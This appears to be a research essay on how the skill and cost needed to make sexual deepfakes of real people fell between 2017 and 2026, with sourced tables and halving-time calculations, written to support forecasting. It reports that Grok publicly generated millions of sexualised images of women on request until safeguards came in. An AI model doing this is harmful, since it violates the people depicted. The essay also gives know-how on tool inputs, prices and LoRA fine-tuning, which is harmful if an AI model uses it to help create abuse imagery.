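DeepNude needed only one photograph, but the quality of the result depended on which one. Vice got its most realistic nudes from sharp, well-lit pictures of women facing the camera in bikinis, and most other pictures came out with visible flaws. A user who had no picture like that of the victim probably could not make a realistic fake. DeepNude therefore let unskilled actors reach the recognisable standard in June 2019, but they could reach the convincing standard only with favourable photographs.

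The eighteen-month interval also needs some care, because it is counted from a report about video. Developers could start work on nude photographs without waiting for face-swapping software. DeepNude used an image-to-image method published in 2017, about two years before the packaged product came out.

DeepNude's makers withdrew it within days, but copies spread. In 2020 researchers at Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, reported a bot on the messaging app Telegram that returned a fake nude when a user sent it a woman's photograph. Users no longer needed a home computer. One version of the threshold described earlier is for a user who has only a phone, and for photographs it was reached by 2020 at the latest.

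*A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos* (Hao, 2021) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of more than 6.7 million visits in August 2021 to a newer website for undressing women in photographs. One person can make many visits, and some visitors were surely only curious, but the site would be unlikely to draw that much traffic if using it took any special ability.

Histories of deepfake video often include a demonstration from August 2020 that produced only still images, audio and text. Philip Tully and Lee Foster, of the security company FireEye, wanted to know how cheaply a propagandist could adapt published models. *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (Tully and Foster, 2020) describes how they fine-tuned one model to draw portraits of the actor Tom Hanks, another to imitate his voice and a third to write social media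 posts. The portraits took a few hundred photographs, less than a day on one graphics processor and tens of dollars. ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact* (2020) put the cost at less than $100. Training such a model from scratch could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks or months.

Wired reported that the portraits had odd neck folds and skin at full size but could easily pass as real at profile-picture size. The voice sounded somewhat robotic. Tully told Wired that people without much experience could do powerful things with these models. He may have been right, but the demonstration only showed what a data scientist like him could do. The pictures were also ordinary head shots, so it offered no easier way to make a fake nude than existing tools.

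Tully and Foster deliberately left out video. They considered face-swapped and lip-synced video a long-term concern, and thought fake text, photographs and voices were simpler and more believable. Their judgment is fairly good evidence that video still lagged in the summer of 2020, because they were trying to show how dangerous synthetic media had become.

### Video in 2020 and 2021

Three doctoral researchers at University College London tested what a member of the public could do at home. In *Cyber-security implications of deepfakes*, Gerardi, Walters and James (2020) used two leading free programs to put the face of a security company's technical director onto Daniel Craig in a James Bond film. They found that videos made on consumer hardware were "not truly realistic", but thought an experienced and motivated user with a high-end graphics card could produce something that posed a threat.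 The researchers knew far more mathematics and programming than most people, so their result makes it unlikely that unskilled people could make convincing video at home in May 2020.

The best videos of the period came out early the next year, when a TikTok account posted clips in which Tom Cruise seemed to play golf, tell a story and do a coin trick. They drew more than 11 million views on the app and got past several of the best public detection tools. VICE News, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *How Worried Should You Be About Those Tom Cruise Deepfakes?*, disagreed with commentators who concluded that similar fakes would soon flood social media. The clips took a lot of time and money to make. They were the work of Chris Ume, a Belgian visual effects artist on a team of leading deepfake makers, and relied on Miles Fisher, a well-known Cruise impersonator who performed in them.

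The Cruise clips raised the upper limit of quality but did little to help beginners. They are a reminder to forecasters that the skill needed to make the best fakes can stay high, or even rise, while the skill needed to make poor ones falls.

The skill needed to make fake sexual images was falling at about the same time. Some months before autumn 2021, Henry Ajder came across a website that put a face from a single photograph into a pornographic video. Hao described the site in MIT Technology Review without naming it. Users uploaded a photograph, chose a clip from the site's library and saw a preview within seconds, and they could pay for the full version. The site had few users, and it closed to new ones in August 2021 after the magazine repeatedly tried to reach its creator.

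Jezebel described the site's output as "high-fidelity". Hao wrote that many of the swaps were obviously fake, with faces that shimmered and distorted as they turned, although some might pass with a casual observer. Hao's account is probably the better guide because it is more specific about the flaws. The site therefore gave unskilled users recognisable video that was occasionally convincing.

From June 2019, an unskilled person with one photograph of someone and no helper could make a recognisable fake photograph of them, and from about the middle of 2021 a recognisable fake video. An unskilled person who could find 250 photographs and wait two days might have got a video from a hosted service as early as 2019, if a program rather than a person was really doing the work. Convincing video of a chosen person remained out of reach of unskilled people throughout the period. The usual summary,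 that photographs became easy in 2019 and video stayed hard, needs correcting because it compares recognisable photographs with convincing videos.

DeepNude and the single-photograph site both seem to have followed the research by about two years. DeepNude came two years after its underlying method. The site appeared about two years after Vice wrote, in June 2019, that some new face-swapping systems needed only a handful of images. Two cases can't establish a rule, and there is no evidence that the site used any of the systems Vice mentioned.

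Video is hard to fake largely because so many frames have to look right. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 of them. If software draws a face acceptably in 99 percent of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that a whole clip has no bad frame is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because real errors cluster, for example when a head turns. It is too optimistic in another, because it leaves out flicker, which viewers can see even when every frame would look fine by itself. Someone faking a photograph needs only one good picture and can throw away the failures.

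A case from just after the period shows that skill in making fake video was still scarce. In March 2022 hackers broke into a Ukrainian television channel and ran a false caption about surrender to match a fake video of President Zelenskyy. The video was so poor that it didn't fool soldiers, though their government had also warned them to expect something of the kind. Fortune (2022) suggested that perhaps only a few dozen people in the world could make a truly convincing deepfake. That number is a guess and may have been too low by then, but these attackers failed to make a convincing video even though they were able to break into a broadcaster and had a strong reason to make the video good.

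### The attempts side by side

The table separates the two media. Times are for making the fake and usually leave out the time spent learning.

| Date | Tool or attempt | What the user needed | Time | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video** | | | | | |
| Dec 2017 | First Reddit fakes (Cole) | Machine-learning knowledge, hundreds of pictures | Hours with a graphics card, days without | Free software, own computer | Believable at a glance |
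| Jan 2018 | FakeApp | Ability to install software, many pictures, suitable computer | Varied | Own computer | "Varying success" |
| Mar 2019 | Reuters experiment (Baker) | A specialist start-up, cooperative speakers | A few hours | Not stated | Unwarned colleagues felt uneasy |
| By June 2019 | Poynter's attempt | Many pictures, a lot of server space | Several days to extract the pictures, by its estimate | Not stated | Failed |
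| 2019 | Hosted service | 250 photographs | Two days | A fee | Not tested on viewers |
| Late 2019 | Commission (Vice) | A 13-second clip and a willing seller | Samples overnight | $30 | Finished video, not tested on viewers |
| Dec 2019 | Lee's attempt | Some technical confidence, hours of footage, four rented chips | Two weeks | $552 | Disputed |
| May 2020 | University College London test (Gerardi and colleagues) | Research training, consumer hardware | Not stated | Free software, own computer | Not truly realistic |
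| Early 2021 | Tom Cruise clips | A leading effects artist and an impersonator | Long | High | Got past public detection tools |
| Mid-2021 | Single-photograph website (Hao) | One photograph | Seconds for a preview | Free preview, paid download | Often obviously fake, sometimes passable |
| **Photographs** | | | | | |
| June 2019 | DeepNude (Vice) | One suitable photograph, a home computer | 30 seconds | $50, or free with a watermark | Passably realistic at best |
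| 2020 | Telegram bot | One photograph, a phone | Short | Free, or a small fee | Recognisable |
| Aug 2020 | FireEye portraits, no nudity (Tully and Foster) | Machine-learning skill, a few hundred photographs | Under a day | Tens of dollars | Passable at thumbnail size |

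## The record from 2022 to 2026

Unskilled people could already make recognisable fakes by the end of 2021, so the changes still possible were in how good the fakes looked, what they showed, how much they cost and how many people knew about the tools.

Most of the evidence for these years comes from researchers who counted models, audited websites and collected thousands of posts. For good ethical reasons, they didn't make fakes of real people. The evidence therefore includes a lot about which tools existed and what they were advertised to do, but very little about the results beginners got when they tried them.

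### Open-weight models and shared likenesses

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight diffusion models, in 2022. These models could generate nudes from a simple written description but were worse at making them look like a named person, so users fine-tuned the models to get the likeness.

Most of them used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes little computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. If one layer of the model is a grid of d × k numbers, LoRA learns two thin grids, d × r and r × k, and adds their product to the original. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and an r of 10, it learns 20,000 numbers instead of a million. The add-on is a small file that anyone with the original model can use.

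*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models on a large model-sharing site that uploaders had tagged as showing a celebrity, from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. It found 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads, and 80 percent used LoRA. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when another developer released a better open-weight model, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The researchers labelled about 2,000 models of identifiable people by hand, and 96 percent of these depicted women.

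Many uploaders said they had trained their models on as few as 20 photographs, although some of the most popular models used about 200. Hawkins and colleagues also write that training can take about 15 minutes on a consumer computer, but that figure comes from a single online video, which called for a graphics card near the top of the consumer range. An unskilled person probably couldn't have trained a model alone in 2024.

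Using a finished model took less skill than making one. Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models. One person uploaded 975, while about half uploaded just one each. The average was more than 5,000 downloads per uploader, so a few experts were supplying many novices, as Hwang had predicted. This mostly helped novices make fakes of famous people, because anyone was unlikely to have uploaded a model of someone the user knew personally.

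The number of downloads is a poor measure of abuse, because one person can download many models or the same one twice, and many downloaders may have wanted ordinary portraits. Ding and colleagues describe most of these models as sexual, but the original count doesn't establish that. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of them "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw". Nobody has measured the true share, which could be much higher because the site banned sexual depictions of real people, giving uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

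### Nudification services

Most people without technical skills used a website instead. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) went through 20 nudification sites as a customer would, stopping before they generated an image. Nineteen of the sites were explicitly about undressing women. A user had to upload an image, click a button and download the result.

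*The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same audit, reported an average price of $0.64 a picture in August 2024 and a lowest price of $0.06. Some sites delivered in about 15 seconds. Four never asked the user to log in, even to pay, and none checked whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

The average depends on which of a site's prices is used. At their cheapest paid tier, the 19 automated sites averaged $0.31 a picture. Rochman's figure of "as little as $0.31" appears to be this average, so the cheapest pictures cost much less. Eight sites undressed a photograph for free but blurred the result or put a large watermark on it until the user paid, as DeepNude's free version had done in 2019.

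The twentieth site charged $20 for each picture, which a person helped to make. That is about 65 times the average automated price for the same kind of product in the same month. This is only one seller, but it gives a fairer idea of what automation saved than the comparison by Gibson and colleagues, who set pictures at $0.64 against commissioned videos at an average of $87.50. Videos have always taken more work than photographs, so packaging doesn't explain all of that gap.

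Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found 34 providers of fake sexual images with more than 24 million unique visitors in one month of 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites in March 2026, with an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month over the preceding winter. The institute concludes that the market appears to have grown, and it probably has, but these two counts are weak evidence of how much. The second count has more than five times as many sites but only about two-thirds more visitors, so its average site had far fewer visitors. A more thorough search for small sites could produce the same pattern without any growth. The number of sites also overstates the number of separate systems, since five of the 20 sites in the 2024 audit sold access to their model to customers who wanted to open their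 own sites.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also included face-swapping tools, general image and video editors, and programs for changing clothes in fashion photographs, if they lacked safeguards against sexual use. Some of the 40 million visitors must have come for those other purposes. Download totals for phone apps can also overcount abusers. If ten million people install a photo editor and one in a hundred uses it to undress somebody, the download total is a hundred times the number of abusers. Such totals are better evidence of how many people had access to a tool. In March 2026, the institute's researchers easily found nudification apps in both of the main app stores. When they repeated the searches in June, the apps no longer appeared.

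None of these studies measured how realistic the pictures were. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count nearly 200 programs that let non-technical users make a fake within minutes, and write that viewers can often tell the results are fake. They infer this from the design of the tools and did not test it on viewers. Many of the tools used older face-swapping and DeepNude code trained on far fewer pictures than Stable Diffusion. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described the images and videos that AI tools could make from photographs of a person as highly realistic. Some nudification sites still told customers that certain kinds of photograph gave better results, as had been true of DeepNude. An unskilled person could probably make a convincing fake nude from a good photograph at some point between 2022 and 2026, but the evidence doesn't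 allow a more exact date.

### Commissioning did not disappear

People went on paying others to make fake videos even after fake pictures became available for less than a dollar. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied the largest forum for sexual deepfakes, which closed in May 2025. Commissioned videos cost $87.50 on average, nearly three times what Vice's reporter had paid in 2019. That average comes from only 58 posts that gave a price, ranging from $1 to $1,500, so it doesn't show that videos became more expensive. Forum members warned buyers about offers below $50, which suggests that cheap work was often bad or fraudulent.

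Han and colleagues also read 1,229 posts from the forum's guides to see what makers found difficult. The most common difficulties were getting enough pictures of the face, learning the software and having powerful hardware, the same obstacles makers had faced in 2018. Making face-swapped video of the quality this forum's members wanted still took skill.

Some buyers began to commission models for making fakes instead of finished fakes. On one model-sharing site, users could offer a reward for something they couldn't make themselves. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Most were for tools that steer an image model towards something it handles badly. The researchers confirmed that 323 were for depictions of real people, and classed 24 of those as explicit. The numbers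 are small, but a buyer can use one model of a person to make any number of pictures, instead of getting a single video.

*From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* describes 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on an ordinary freelance site. One service on offer was training sexually explicit models to order, which the researchers hadn't seen documented before. About three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Although 83 percent of the listings offered features that could be used for deepfakes, more than half of the sellers targeted a subscription site for adult performers, so many customers may have wanted an invented person rather than a real one.

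### Short video

From 2021, unskilled people could put a face into an existing pornographic clip. Newer image-to-video models start from a photograph and generate the frames that follow, guided by a written description. The user doesn't need an existing clip or pictures of the victim from other angles.

Hosted services had begun to offer this kind of result by August 2024, when nine of the 20 audited sites could put the person in a photograph into sexual scenes, in some cases on video. By March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue was describing sites that offered full-length pornographic videos made from a customer's script. These are the sites' own descriptions, and the results, especially the long videos, may have been much worse than advertised.

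*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives better evidence of what people were actually making. The researchers collected 3,661 threads from an anonymous forum where members request sexual fakes and others make them for free. From 27 January to 8 March 2026, they identified 24,105 fakes, 34 percent of which were videos. They counted all 8,203 videos after checking a random sample of 200, of which more than 98 percent were AI-made sexual content.

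Most of the clips lasted five to eight seconds. Images were still more common, probably because they need less computing power. Cui and colleagues found that one developer charged about 17 times as much to generate a clip as an image. On a home computer, a clip could take 5 to 50 minutes, depending on how well the user had set up the software.

Video made from a single photograph therefore went from an extra on some sites in August 2024 to a third of this forum's output by early 2026. By then, an unskilled person could get a recognisable clip of this kind, but it is less clear whether the clip would be convincing. Viewers spotted most of the animated photographs in the small 2025 test by Sarfraz and colleagues. The generators have improved since, but there is no later test.

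The forum also gives some reason to doubt that the skill threshold had fallen to nothing. Its members posted 16,876 requests in those 41 days, about 400 a day, at a time when many websites would have made such an image for less than a dollar. The researchers found matching replies to only 22.6 percent of the requests, although they matched faces automatically and probably missed some. Some requesters may not have wanted to pay or leave a payment record, and others may have wanted better results than a cheap site produced. Some probably enjoyed involving other people in the abuse. Many may also not have known about the websites or been able to use them well. The study can't separate these reasons, so it doesn't show how many requesters lacked the skill.

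Skill was concentrated among those who answered. Most members posted anonymously, but 61 named accounts had posted at least five fakes each and together produced about a fifth of the total. The most active of these accounts posted 780. Seventeen of the 61 gave other members technical advice.

### Who the targets were

Of the people targeted in the forum's fakes, 55.8 percent were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues compare this with 4.7 percent in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has moved from public figures to people in the users' social circles.

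The shift is probably real, but these two percentages exaggerate it because they come from different kinds of sites. Earlier researchers had studied sites where makers published fakes for a wide audience, and one of those sites allowed only fakes of celebrities. On the 2026 forum, people could request fakes of anyone they wanted. On a similar forum in 2018, the share of requests for private people might have been well above 4.7 percent, since FakeApp users were already making videos of their acquaintances in January of that year.

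Errors in sorting the pictures matter less. The program that separated celebrities from other people was right on 88 of 100 test images. If it made mistakes equally often in both directions, the true share p satisfies 0.88p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.558, which gives about 58 percent. A more serious problem is that a picture of an invented woman would also count as a non-celebrity. The requests help check this because many of them came with a photograph of the intended target. Nearly 75 percent were for people who weren't celebrities, under a definition that counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

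The change in technology is another reason to believe in a shift. When a fake required hundreds of pictures of someone, or even 20 good ones, film stars were much easier targets than classmates. By 2026 one photograph was enough for a picture or a short video. The forum's fakes fit this explanation. The most common image model there was used for 36 percent of the celebrity pictures but only 18 percent of the others, probably because people had shared so many ready-made likenesses of celebrities for it. Users rarely needed a trained likeness to make videos, and the choice of video model differed much less between the two groups. Sixty percent of the videos showed people who weren't famous.

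### Grok

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted to undress a woman in a photograph had to look for a tool that would do it. Then Grok began doing it for free, replying publicly to people who asked in a comment under the woman's post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. The forum that Cui and colleagues studied a few weeks later received about 590 fakes a day. The first figure includes images of people in underwear and swimwear, while the second covers only explicit material, but that difference probably doesn't explain all of the more than 400-fold gap.

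The Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked at what users asked for, which the centre's researchers had not done. It found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 asking Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. Users typically posted these requests under pictures the women had shared themselves, and often made them more degrading as the thread went on. So a large part of the episode did involve photographs of real women. The search can't show how large, because it would have missed requests with unusual wording, and some of those it caught may have been harmless.

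xAI limited the function to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. Grok then appeared to stop producing such pictures, yet people still posted more than 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. Some may not have heard that it had stopped working. Others may have meant the request itself to humiliate the woman, who could read it under her own picture.

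With Grok, users no longer had to find a nudification website or trust it with a payment. Mehta and colleagues think finding the right tool is the main obstacle, and the Grok episode is better evidence for this than their own trial, although publicity and the lack of immediate punishment must also have encouraged people.

### When use became common

Measuring the delay between a tool becoming available and people commonly using it requires knowing how many people were making fakes each year, but nobody collected that information. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that little research has measured how many people have had fake sexual images made of them, because most surveys ask about the sharing of images.

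In the widest survey, which covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent said somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The true figure could be higher, because a person whose picture stays on a stranger's phone may never find out. However, some respondents may have meant pictures edited by hand. The report also cites a finding that 15 percent of British adults had seen deepfake pornographic images. This is weak evidence of how many people were making them, because a single widely shared picture can reach millions.

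Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 percent of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13 percent of British teenagers had experienced one. "Experienced" could cover seeing a fake as well as being its target. The American figure is consistent with very different numbers of victims. Suppose every school has 1,000 students and everyone hears about every case at their school. If 15 percent of schools had one victim each and the rest had none, 15 percent of students would have heard of a case, but only about one in 6,700 would have been a victim. If fewer students hear about each case, the number of victims could be many times greater.

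These surveys don't show when the problem began, but the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, says that schools had begun to deal with students' use of nudification apps "in the last year". That points to 2024, or perhaps late 2023. A small survey by Mehta and colleagues fits with this. They asked 39 students about deepfakes before the trial they published in April 2023. About 85 percent had heard of them, but only three had tried to make one, all using free phone apps for jokes. Students at one university can't represent teenagers in general, and some might not admit to making sexual fakes, but the survey is some evidence that young people with good computer skills weren't routinely making deepfakes of any kind by then.

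For photographs, the delay was about four or five years, counting from DeepNude in 2019 or the Telegram bot of 2020 to the reports from schools around 2024. Counting any large audience as common use shortens the delay to about two years, because one undressing website was already drawing millions of visits in August 2021. *My body is not your Porn* (2026) describes a South Korean chat room with more than 220,000 participants and a bot that made a fake from one photograph in five to seven seconds, though many participants may only have watched.

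For video, the delay was at most about four and a half years, from the mid-2021 website that needed only a single photograph to the forum posts of early 2026. Video may have become common well before anyone counted it, and the early website made a different and more limited kind of fake.

People made millions of sexualised images with Grok within about two weeks of getting the "edit image" button. The long delay for photographs probably reflects how long it took for people to hear about such tools and for sellers to advertise them and make payment easy. Difficulty of use can't have been the main cause, because DeepNude already needed only one picture and a click. A forecaster who took four or five years as the normal warning time would have been badly wrong about a tool built into an app that hundreds of millions of people already had.

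### The tools side by side

The times again exclude time spent learning. The last column describes what users got or what sellers advertised, because none of these researchers tested whether viewers found the results convincing.

| Date | Tool or method | What the user needed | Time | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Video** | | | | | |
| By 2024 | Commission on a specialist forum (Han and colleagues) | Pictures of the target and a willing seller | Varied | $87.50 on average, from $1 to $1,500 | Finished face-swapped video |
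| Aug 2024 | Some nudification sites (Gibson and colleagues) | One photograph, a browser | Not stated | A fee | Sexual scenes, sometimes on video |
| Early 2026 | Request on an anonymous forum (Cui and colleagues) | One photograph and a willing stranger | Varied | Free | Picture or short clip, with 22.6% of requests answered |
| Early 2026 | Open-weight video model at home (Cui and colleagues) | One photograph, some technical confidence, a powerful graphics card | 5 to 50 minutes | Free software, own computer | Clips of five to eight seconds |
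| **Photographs** | | | | | |
| Nov 2022 to Dec 2024 | Ready-made model of a celebrity (Hawkins and colleagues) | Ability to install and run an image model | Not stated | Free software, own computer | Any number of pictures of that person |
| By Dec 2024 | Fine-tuning a model of a chosen person (Hawkins and colleagues) | About 20 photographs, some technical confidence, a powerful graphics card | 15 minutes, by one claim | Free software, own computer | Any number of pictures of that person |
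| Aug 2024 | Nudification sites (Gibson and colleagues) | One photograph, a browser | From about 15 seconds | $0.64 on average, from 6 cents | Advertised as realistic nudes |
| By early 2026 | South Korean chat-room bot (*My body is not your Porn*) | One photograph, a messaging app | 5 to 7 seconds | More for explicit or sharper pictures | Sexual fake |
| Dec 2025 to Jan 2026 | Grok (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | A picture and a request in ordinary words | Not stated | Free until 9 January | Sexualised pictures, many in underwear or swimwear |
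| Mar 2026 | Nudification sites (Institute for Strategic Dialogue) | One photograph, a browser | Not stated | Usually 10 to 50 cents after a few free tries | Advertised as nudes and sexual scenes |

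## Calculating the rate of fall and testing it on video

Two prices at two dates are enough to calculate how fast a cost fell. The usual measure is the halving time, the number of months the cost takes to fall by half:

halving time = elapsed time × ln 2 ÷ ln(old cost ÷ new cost)

The formula divides the elapsed time by the number of times the cost halved. That number is ln(old cost ÷ new cost) ÷ ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm.

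Lee's face-swapped video cost $552 in December 2019. Five years later, Assaf Keren of the software company Qualtrics spent $20 on a fake video of the company's president to warn colleagues about deepfakes (Brice, 2024, *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake*). The cost fell by a factor of 27.6, or about 4.8 halvings, in 60 months, which gives a halving time of about 12.5 months.

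A different end point changes the calculated rate a great deal. In February 2023 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted a fake video of himself giving a lecture. It cost him $11 and took eight minutes, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake* (2023). The price fell from $552 to $11 in 38 months, which is about 5.6 halvings, or one every 6.7 months, and then rose between Mollick's video and Keren's.

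The starting price is just as uncertain. Lee paid for a full week of training to get the best result he could. If he had stopped after three days, the bill would have been about $237, and the halving time measured to Keren's video would have been 16.8 months. At about the same time, Victor Riparbelli, who ran the deepfake company Synthesia, estimated that the computing for a top-quality face swap cost $100 to $300, according to Input. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in January 2019 that people who made sexual fakes on request were charging about $20 per fake.

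| Start | End | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $552, Lee's bill | $20, Keren | 60 | Halves every 12.5 months |
| $552, Lee's bill | $11, Mollick | 38 | Halves every 6.7 months |
| $300, Riparbelli's higher estimate | $20, Keren | About 60 | Halves every 15 months |
| $100, Riparbelli's lower estimate | $20, Keren | About 60 | Halves every 26 months |
| $20, commissioned fake | $20, Keren | 71 | No change |
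| $11, Mollick | $20, Keren | 22 | Doubles every 25 months |

The spread is mainly due to these people paying for different things. Lee put one man's face onto another's in existing footage. Mollick needed only a photograph and a minute of audio to make a talking head, though its mouth moved a bit strangely. Brice doesn't explain how Keren made his video. None of the three videos was sexual, and none of their makers was an unskilled actor in the sense used here. The 12.5-month figure is therefore poor evidence about the skill threshold, even though it was correctly calculated from two payments.

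### Prices that should not go into the formula

The gap Gibson and colleagues point to, between $87.50 for a commissioned video and $0.64 for an automated picture, doesn't measure how quickly costs fell. The commission prices were on the forum in late 2023, and the picture prices date from August 2024. Putting those nine months into the formula would give a halving time of less than six weeks, but that would mostly reflect the difference between a video and a photograph.

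DeepNude's price is hard to compare with those of the later websites. Its buyers paid $50 once and could then make any number of pictures, while the websites mostly charged by the picture. The 2019 cost per picture therefore depends on how many pictures each buyer made.

| Pictures made | DeepNude, cost per picture | Websites in August 2024, average per picture | Change over 62 months |
|---|---|---|---|
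| 1 | $50 | $0.64 | Halves every 10 months |
| 10 | $5 | $0.64 | Halves every 21 months |
| 78 | $0.64 | $0.64 | None |
| 500 | $0.10 | $0.64 | Doubles every 23 months |

Using the $0.31 average for the sites' cheapest paid tiers instead moves the break-even point from 78 pictures to 161. Someone who wanted a single picture couldn't always buy one for cents. Gibson and colleagues found four sites that sold only one plan, at an average of $16 a month. For that buyer, the price fell from $50 to $16, a halving time of about 38 months. A forecast about a teenager with one photograph of a classmate therefore needs a different price from one about a man who makes hundreds of fakes, even if both use the same website.

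The average commission price can rise even as the work gets easier. Suppose a forum handles eight simple jobs at $20 and two hard ones at $200, an average of $56. Later, every job costs a quarter less, but seven of the eight customers with simple jobs have moved to automated sites. The forum now handles one job at $15 and two at $150, so its average price has nearly doubled to $105.

Something like this may have happened on the largest forum for sexual deepfakes. According to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, the market had split into fast, cheap fakes and expensive custom work, and buyers paid more for awkward camera angles or for more than one target. The $1,500 at the top of the price range was a moderator's guess at what a film effects artist would charge for a scene the moderator thought AI couldn't do. The correlation between length and price was 0.29, so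 length accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in price. The researchers say they can't tell whether prices changed over time, because most negotiations were private. The rise from $20 in 2018 to $87.50 in this sample is therefore no more reliable as a trend than the drop from $552 to $20.

### Treating each input separately

The money, time, computing power and expertise needed don't all fall at the same rate. The formula works for money unless the new cost is zero, which would require dividing by zero. Keren told Brice that he paid $20 "because I was lazy, not because I couldn't do it for free", so the new cost could have been zero. Replacing zero with one cent gives a halving time of 3.8 months, and a tenth of a cent gives 3.1, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

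Free tools aren't unusual. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, tested apps by asking them to undress AI-made pictures of fictional women. Its *Dangerous by Design* reports that 38 of the 95 listings it found in the two main app stores could do it. The testers paid for nothing, but they judged some apps that had no free features by the templates on offer.

One way to avoid the zero is to assign a dollar value to the user's time and add it to the money spent. Keren's remark implies that he valued the trouble the $20 tool saved him at more than $20. For someone whose time is worth $60 an hour, $20 equals 20 minutes. A teenager with a free weekend might value the same 20 minutes at almost nothing, so the total must be calculated separately for each group.

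The formula can also use time, if time is measured the same way at both dates. Comparing Lee's two weeks with Mollick's eight minutes gives a halving time of 3.4 months. But Lee's computer ran unattended for one of those weeks, and he presumably didn't work around the clock during the other. If he spent 20 hours working at the computer, the halving time is 5.3 months.

For still pictures, processing time hardly fell after 2019. Firstpost reported that DeepNude took barely 15 seconds, while Vice reported 30. Some of the websites audited in 2024 also took about 15 seconds. The halving time is therefore about five years if Vice's computer was the more typical one, but if Firstpost's was, processing time did not fall at all.

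The available figures give only upper limits on the computing power needed. According to The Daily Dot, Lee's four chips ran for a week, so a video like his needed at most 672 chip-hours, and possibly far less. By early 2026 a home user could make a short clip with one powerful card in at most 50 minutes. Dividing 672 hours by 50 minutes suggests an 800-fold fall, but because both figures are upper limits, the true fall could be larger or smaller. To show that the requirement fell at least tenfold, a researcher would need evidence that a similar clip in 2019 required at least ten times the 2026 figure.

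The hardware requirement didn't fall in every respect. Each of Lee's chips had 16 gigabytes of memory. Cui and colleagues write that a common video model of the mid-2020s required 24, three times as much as a typical image model and more than many users had. The work took much less time but needed a card with more memory. Users of hosted services avoided both requirements.

The number of photographs required shows most clearly why a fitted curve can mislead. A hosted face-swapping service required 250 pictures of the target in 2019, and the website that appeared around mid-2021 required one. That is eight halvings in about two years, or one every three months. Extending the curve to autumn 2021 gives half a photograph, which is impossible. Ajder gave Jezebel a better description of the change, saying that tools had normally needed hundreds or thousands of images until pre-trained models arrived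 that needed a few or even one.

Expertise has no natural unit, so we can't say that it fell by half, but we can rank levels of it. To make a face-swapped video, users first had to assemble software, then install a program, and later upload a picture. Each change came with a product. Researchers could measure expertise as the hours of instruction a group needs before half its members succeed. Nobody did this for sexual fakes, and the only comparable trial, the one with 39 students, tested just two levels of help.

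### A smooth curve or a series of steps

A halving time implies a smooth exponential fall. If the starting cost is c₀ and the halving time is H, the cost after t months is

c(t) = c₀ × 2^(−t/H)

In a step model, the cost stays level until a new product appears, drops at once, and stays level again. Both this model and the smooth one can fit any two data points, so testing them takes a third. The smooth curve through Lee's $552 and Keren's $20 implies a price of about $67 in February 2023, when Mollick paid $11. The curve through Lee's and Mollick's figures implies about $1.14 in December 2024, when Keren paid $20. The smooth model is far off both times, although some of the error must come from comparing such different videos.

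Prices for still pictures are a fairer test because the product is nearly the same throughout. The price of a single picture fell from $50 in June 2019 to 31 cents in August 2024. At that rate, it would reach about 7 cents by March 2026. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found usual prices of 10 to 50 cents that month, but its summary gives a lowest price of $1, which is hard to reconcile with that range. Neither figure shows a continuing fall. The evidence therefore favours a large drop followed by a fairly level stretch, though the two surveys didn't cover the same sites.

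Better data would quickly show whether the cost fell smoothly or in steps. Suppose researchers had asked similar beginners to make the same harmless face swap every month from December 2019 to December 2024, and the cost fell from $552 to $20. Under the smooth model, the cost would drop about 5 percent every month. With two equal steps, it would drop about 81 percent in each of two months and stay the same in the other 58. Even rough measurements could distinguish these patterns, provided the researchers kept measuring in months when nobody released anything.

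They would also have to separate the difficulty of a task from the number of people doing it. Fortune (2023) reported that links advertising undressing services on social media had increased by more than 2,400 percent since the start of that year. A smooth rise in users can follow a single sudden drop in the skill needed, because people hear about a tool at different times. But the step model is too easy to fit afterwards, since almost any fall in the skill needed will have some product release near it. A forecaster who believes in steps should name in advance the kind of release that would count.

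The choice between the models affects what a forecaster should watch. If costs fall smoothly, last year's prices help predict next year's. If they fall in steps, prices can stay level until a product makes the task easy, so it is more useful to estimate how long someone will take to build that product.

### Forecasting video from the end of 2022

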